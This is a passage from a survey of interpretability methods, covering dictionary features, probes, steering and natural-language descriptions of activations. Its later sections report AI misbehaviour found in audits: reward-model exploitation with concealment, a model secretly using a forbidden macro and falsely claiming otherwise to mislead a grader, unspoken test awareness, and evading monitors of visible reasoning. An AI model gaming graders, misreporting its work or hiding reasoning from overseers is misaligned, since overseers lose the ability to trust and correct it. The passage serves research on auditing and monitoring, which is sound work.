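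A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. Barez and colleagues, describing work by Chanin and colleagues, give the example of a feature for words that start with S that fails to activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. The sparsity penalty favors this, as it favors "red cube" over "red" plus "cube", because one direction for the whole combination needs less total strength than two.

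Absorption causes a feature to stay inactive on some inputs where it would be expected to activate. Researchers can't find these inputs by looking only at those that activate the feature. For a first-letter feature, they can train a probe to recognize a word's first letter, then look for words where the probe detects the letter, the feature is inactive, and another active feature has a direction similar to the probe's.

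Peng and colleagues argue that splitting is a stage that larger dictionaries outgrow. They prove that a dictionary too small to hold every true feature still recovers the most common ones, if its reconstruction error is close to the lowest possible and the data are varied enough. A feature that is active on a share pᵢ of inputs is certain to appear in a dictionary of size m if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features less common than the m most common, and C is a constant. The guarantee covers only part of the dictionary. If the shares fall in proportion to 1/i², where i is a feature's rank, a dictionary of 10,000 features is certain to contain only about the 100 most common, ignoring constants. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more.

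Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They used dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features:

- Common features should survive as dictionaries grow. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger one.
- Dictionaries from different datasets should overlap. They shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in data, gave at most 15 percent and usually close to none.
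- General features that disappear through splitting should eventually return. For letter prefixes, cities and species, dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 features were best at recovering both general and specific categories.

The feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore come mostly from a setting that allows too few active features.

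These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less across seeds. Peng and colleagues measured how many features of a small dictionary survive in larger ones, while Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries of equal size. Common features can survive while each larger dictionary adds many rare ones that vary with the seed.

The theory also allows some freedom in the directions. If the specific feature is active only when the general one is, we can subtract some of the general direction from the specific one and raise the general feature's strength to compensate. This changes neither the activations nor the inputs on which each feature is active, so the data can determine those inputs without determining the features' directions.

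### Features from random networks

A convincing description of a feature doesn't show that the model learned the feature in training. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Many of the resulting features still got plausible automatic descriptions. This can happen because a random network passes on information about the text it receives, and an autoencoder can find patterns in that text.

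In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on synthetic data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them, but three other types recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent.

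In that second test, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance in the data, so this common measure of quality didn't show which had found more true features. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts. In the first test, TopK found nearly all the true features, so the failures there weren't due to a lack of true features.

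For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three versions that kept some of their random starting values:

- The decoder directions stayed fixed.
- The encoder directions stayed fixed, while the thresholds and the decoder could learn.
- The decoder directions could move, but only as long as their cosine with the starting direction was at least 0.8.

On Gemma 2, the third version came close to full training. Descriptions of its features predicted their activity with 88 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent after full training. It worked just as well for editing facts, such as which country a city is in. At one setting, it explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent after full training.

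This control is weaker than it seems, because a cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so a turn of 37 degrees can add a lot of learned information. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 58 percent and editing was less successful. But a single feature from that version could still predict a given concept as well as one from a trained autoencoder. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so doing well on this test is weak evidence that the features are correct.

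Korznikov and colleagues had also noticed that the loss stopped falling early in training, when the decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. If directions barely move, they will still partly depend on the random seed, which could explain some of the disagreement between runs.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Defining features as variables in a computation has a similar problem, because interchange interventions, which swap a variable's value between two inputs, depend on a map from activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network matches any program for the same task. The main conditions are that different inputs have different activations and that the later layers can produce every output.

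The three-pixel images show how this works. Suppose the adding network had an extra layer at the start that only copied the three pixels. Consider a strange program with two variables:

- Does pixel 1 match pixel 3?
- Does pixel 2 match pixel 3?

It answers 1 if the two variables have the same value. This is right for all eight images, but it uses pixel 3, which the network ignores.

We can translate each image into the values of these two variables plus the color of pixel 3. No two images get the same translation, so we can also translate back. To swap the first variable, we translate the base image, replace that variable's value with its value for the source image, and translate the result back into pixels. With 001 as the base and 000 as the source, the result is 101. The network and the program both output 0. Their outputs match for every swap, so the program passes the test perfectly.

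We would reject this program if we used a linear map. If we swap the first variable between 000 and 001, the program's answer should be 0 whichever image is the base. The network gives that answer only if x₁ + x₂ is close to 1. This sum is 0 for both images, so the swap has to raise it by about 1 in both cases. But if a linear swap raises the sum when one image is the base, it lowers the sum by the same amount when the other is.

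Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to match language models with random weights to a program that identifies who receives something in a sentence. The match was 100 percent, even though the models couldn't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. A match that needs only a simple map may therefore be evidence that a network has learned an algorithm, but there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

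The claim that a network computes a variable is therefore meaningful only if we restrict the map. We usually require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that models represent some concepts nonlinearly, so this restriction could be wrong for some features. It also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. A simple map is enough to match the adding network to either the variable "equal?" or the pair of variables "both black" and "both white".

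### Which experiments could decide

Several researchers have stopped looking for a single correct set of features. Paulo and Belrose treat a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose looking for what stays the same across runs and models. They cite studies in which an algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed.

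Similarity across models could also support the idea that a model has one correct set of features. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces that features span are similar in different language models. This is better evidence for shared subspaces than for shared individual features. The similarity may also come from training on similar text.

Joshi and colleagues argue that what researchers can identify depends on what they can do to the model. For comparison, a magnetized iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, so telling them apart takes a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them without new data or assumptions.

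The main positions predict different results:

| Position | More data and larger dictionaries | Rotating an activation within a shared subspace |
|---|---|---|
| There is one correct set of directions | The number of shared features keeps rising, and lost general features return | The output depends on particular directions |
| Only the subspaces are correct | Some features never match, but their subspaces do | No direction is special |
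| Several lists are each right for a purpose | Features keep splitting and merging | Different parts of the model respond to different directions |

Researchers could compare these predictions by training dictionaries of several sizes with many seeds, keeping the number of active features the same across sizes. They should report the number of shared features as well as the percentage, because the percentage can fall while the number rises. They should also repeat the experiment on a copy of the model with random weights. If its dictionaries overlapped just as much, the overlap could come from the text and would be weak evidence of what the model learned.

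The rotation test matters most for the disagreement about subspaces, because it uses the model's behavior instead of another dictionary. Gupta and colleagues' experiment with the circle of weekdays is a small example. A dictionary could divide the plane of that circle in many ways, but seven positions stood out in the model's behavior. The same test is worth trying on the subspaces where Gerasimov and colleagues found unstable features.

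## Which kinds of feature can be used inside large models

Researchers could find seven positions on the weekday circle because they already knew the names of the days. Someone who audits a new commercial model may have only a strange conversation and a vague suspicion about its cause. The model is also too large to rerun for every possible feature. These limits create a different problem for each definition of a feature.

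### Moving the definitions inside the model

Masks work on a large model's input, where the parts are words or image patches, but they are much less useful on its activations. One layer of Gemma 2's smaller version has 2,304 positions for each token, which allows about 10⁶⁹³ masks. A position also rarely means anything by itself. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) summarized each text by the highest value that each position reached in it, and classifiers trained on these summaries did poorly.

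An activation has no natural blank value either. In the adding network, the image 110 gives the hidden activation (1, 0). If we hide h₁ by setting it to 0, we get (0, 0), which is the activation for unequal pixels, so the network outputs 0. If we instead set h₁ to its average over all eight images, the network outputs 1/4, which no image produces.

Rules could set conditions on dictionary features instead of words, but a dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs to search. A rule's precision would also depend on altered activations that the model might never produce.

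Queries are easier to use inside a model if another model answers them. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about activations, such as which language a text is in. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers, and a question can suggest which false answer to give.

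Finding a concept direction requires labeled examples. People used to have to produce these, but a language model can now write them once someone has thought of the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 examples for each concept, at less than $0.00006 per generated example, so the data for one concept cost less than a cent.

Dictionary features need no labels, and they do have a blank value, which is a strength of zero. To change feature i from its strength fᵢ to a new value α, researchers replace the activation a with

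a + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. The part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays as it was. The main costs come earlier, in training the dictionary and naming its features, and a second training run may find partly different ones. Transcoders that span many layers cost even more.

Variables in the computation are the hardest kind of feature to use in large models. To swap a variable's value, researchers need a hypothesis about the program the model implements, and they have none for most of what a language model does. Decomposing the weights doesn't require such a hypothesis, but the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed was tiny by commercial standards. Formal verifiers also handle only small networks.

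### Detecting a concept that already has a name

If dictionary features are the concepts that a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns than one built from raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods that used the raw activations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

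The researchers measured the gain from adding dictionary classifiers to the available methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on test data, once with dictionary classifiers among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a dictionary classifier was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Dictionaries also gave no advantage when data was scarce, when classes were unbalanced, or when the researchers had deliberately corrupted the training labels.

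Dictionary classifiers often did worse on unfamiliar inputs too. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did respond in several languages, so one feature's success is weak evidence that another will work as well.

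The result also depends on how strong the baselines are. Dictionary classifiers that read only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. When they could use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, they beat the baselines on 19.6 percent. After the researchers gave the baselines a good way to read the whole text as well, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for dictionaries kept disappearing once the researchers had found a strong baseline.

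In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained classifiers to detect whether a user wants to do harm, a task with a direct use in safety. The training data included harmful and harmless requests to Gemma 2, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. They tested the classifiers on different datasets, new jailbreaks and requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

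A linear classifier on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the new data. No single dictionary feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on the new data. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

A dictionary can fail this way without being wrong. In the adding network, the dictionary contains "both black" and "both white" but not "equal". Used alone to detect equal pixels, "both black" misses half the cases and has an AUC of 0.75, while the two features together are perfect. Harmful intent may likewise be a mixture of many features. However, Smith and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which combine all its features. This classifier did significantly worse on the new data than one trained on the original activations, so the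 dictionary had apparently lost some information the task needed.

### Changing what the model writes

To change a model's behavior rather than just detect a concept, researchers steer the model by changing its activations as it writes. Wu and colleagues compared detection and steering for 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2. In the steering test, the model had to follow an instruction and include the concept in its answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero.

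| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both uses) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
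| Direction from a linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Much of the dictionaries' poor performance at detection came from the features' descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed but had a different description. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

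The linear classifier's direction was excellent for detecting a concept but almost useless for steering. "The direction for a concept" can therefore mean two vectors, one that shows whether the concept is present and another that makes the model write about it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better feature names would have made dictionaries look better at steering too. They named features of Gemma 2 after tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature got the tag "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a steering strength for each feature separately.

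With these features, steering worked about as well at several sites as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but still worse than prompting. The comparison favors dictionaries because it compares carefully selected features with LoRA's average on a different list of concepts. But it does show that some features have the effects their names suggest, which matters more for explanation than the score does. Jørgensen and Hansen consider steering a controlled way of damaging a model and think it is more useful in research than in products.

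It is easy to find features whose descriptions don't match what they respond to. Ronge and colleagues searched dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 and found more than 150 features whose descriptions mention coffee. Three have the same description, "references to coffee", but respond to different words. One is active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". To confirm this, the researchers made the feature strongly negative and had the model continue a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote about a casket without using the word "coffin".

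This feature is active on a clearly defined set of tokens, those containing "coff", but its description is wrong. Other features were harder to interpret. One, supposedly about drinks such as wine and coffee, was not active on the word "coffee" by itself but was active on "cup of poison". Another was described as being about climate change but was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens.

The effect of steering also depended on its strength in unexpected ways. When Ronge and colleagues raised a tennis feature slightly, the model's favorite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at twice that strength. They chose these cases as warnings, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. In the same search, they found a coffee feature that responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese and steered the model as expected. But someone who relies on a feature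 to catch dangerous behavior needs to know in advance whether it will work as expected.

### Finding features that nobody has named

All of these tests start with a concept that someone can name and label, which suits linear classifiers because they need labeled examples. Defenders of dictionaries reply that dictionaries are mainly useful for finding things researchers hadn't thought to look for.

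Smith and colleagues, for example, used dictionary features to find that the harmful and harmless requests in their experiment differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They removed these differences before comparing methods. Otherwise, the linear classifier might have learned to detect brackets instead of harmful intent.

Kantamneni and colleagues found two more faulty datasets in this way. In one, a feature for punctuation separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts ended in a period more often. The other was a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature seemed to detect bad grammar but was active on many sentences labeled "grammatical", most of which turned out to be ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from the collection, the majority vote differed from the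 label for 25 percent of them.

Ordinary classifiers could have revealed both problems. When the researchers ran a linear classifier that separates human from ChatGPT text on 2.8 million tokens of other writing, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they tried this after finding the answer with the dictionary. They also point out that a classifier gives only one direction for each task, while a dictionary can separate several clues. These cases are good evidence that dictionaries help people notice problems, but they don't do much to show that simpler methods would fail.

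A more demanding test is to hide something in a model and ask an investigator to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some of its training texts described a made-up Oxford study of 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. An AI agent investigated this model with various tools and succeeded if it traced the odd behavior to the model's knowledge of the flaws.

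A dictionary trained on ordinary text didn't reliably help the agent. It contained a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for flaws in reward models. Earlier researchers had more success with a dictionary whose training data included the made-up study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that such a dictionary may be little more than a complicated way to search the training data. Dictionaries therefore seem better at finding features that are common in their training data than the rare ones that auditors are often looking for.

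### Describing activations in sentences

The agent did better with a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation a and generates a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which uses only the copy's earlier layers, takes those paragraphs and produces an estimate â of the activation. Training lowers the squared error ‖a − â‖², much as in a sparse autoencoder, but text replaces the list of strengths, so a feature can be anything that a sentence can express.

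Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both networks on summaries of the text that produced each activation, because the verbalizer otherwise writes nonsense. After this training, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raises this to between 60 and 80 percent by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

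This reward encourages descriptions that distinguish activations, whether or not the model uses the difference. In the three-pixel example, suppose a description of the adding network's hidden layer mentions only whether pixels 1 and 2 are equal. When they are equal, the best estimate is (½, ½), and such descriptions explain a third of the variance. If they also mention whether the equal pixels are black or white, they explain all of it, although the network's answer doesn't depend on the color. A false remark doesn't lower the reward if the reconstructor ignores it, and descriptions in a secret code would earn as much reward as descriptions in English.

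Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for secret codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

False claims in the descriptions were a serious problem. Another model compared the claims with the text that each activation came from. Claims about general themes were accurate more often than names and quotations. One description cited a chronicle that was never mentioned in the source passage, which was about Korean historical records. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but an average difference can't show whether any particular claim is true.

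Such comparisons work for claims about the text, but a claim about the model's plans needs a different test, such as editing the description. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the next line with a word such as "mouse" or "house" about half of the time.

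A sentence is also less well defined than a direction. The verbalizer's wording is partly random, so the same activation can get different descriptions, and the set of inputs a sentence covers isn't fixed until someone decides which descriptions mean the same thing. The method is slow too, because a description can be almost 500 tokens long. Describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation could take nearly half a million tokens.

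### What the laboratories use

Anthropic has combined several kinds of feature in its audits of new models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Sentences describing the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

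In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculator that returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. The researchers tested this hypothesis with dictionary features and confirmed it by finding that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question.

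Auditors also want to know whether a model recognizes a test without writing that it does, since it might behave differently in real use. The researchers described 50 random tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4 percent of real coding sessions. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in what it wrote. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate of 26 percent on one set of programming problems.

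To check these figures, the researchers used a labeled concept, subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding this direction raised the rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The figures are still only useful for comparisons. On an evaluation about blackmail, the model openly mentioned a test in more conversations than the method flagged.

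Anthropic also used feature dictionaries and sentences describing activations on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the company's methods, lists dictionary features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In one training task, the model used a macro against instructions and added a line of code claiming that it hadn't. The sentences described this line as a way to mislead the grader.

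Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September. Its section on the reliability of the alignment assessment includes analyses of the model's internals. The model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which is a good reason to examine its activations as well.

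After their tests, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, but kept them for investigating puzzling failures. They expected linear classifiers to be useful for monitoring large models with little compute, because the classifiers had done so well at detecting harmful intent.

The last column of the table gives a lower limit, because companies don't publish everything they do.

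| Kind of feature | Who supplies it | What someone can guarantee | Largest model with a published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the input | The input, after someone chooses the units and the fill-in | That the visible parts fix the answer, in small networks | Llama 3.1 |
| Rule (anchor) | A search through conditions that someone lists | Precision on altered copies, with a chosen probability | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) |
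| Answer to a query | A person or a language model writes the questions | That a classifier used nothing but the answers, if it receives nothing else | Claude Opus 4.6, for questions about activations, without this guarantee |
| Labeled concept | A person or a language model provides examples | A limit on false discoveries, for about 20 concepts | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Dictionary direction | Training finds it and a language model names it | That only one dictionary fits, if the activations meet strict conditions | Claude Mythos Preview |
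| Region of activation space | Training finds it and someone chooses a cutoff | Nothing so far | Llama 3.1 |
| Variable in the computation | A researcher's hypothesis or a decomposition of the weights | Agreement with a program on the swaps tested | Llama 3 for swaps, 67 million parameters for decomposed weights |
| Sentence | A trained copy of the model | Nothing so far | Claude Mythos Preview |

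An auditor who reads sentences describing a model's activations relies on the sentences matching the activations, which nothing guarantees. Training could make them stop matching. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns against rewarding a model for activations with harmless descriptions, because the model could learn to produce such activations without behaving any better.
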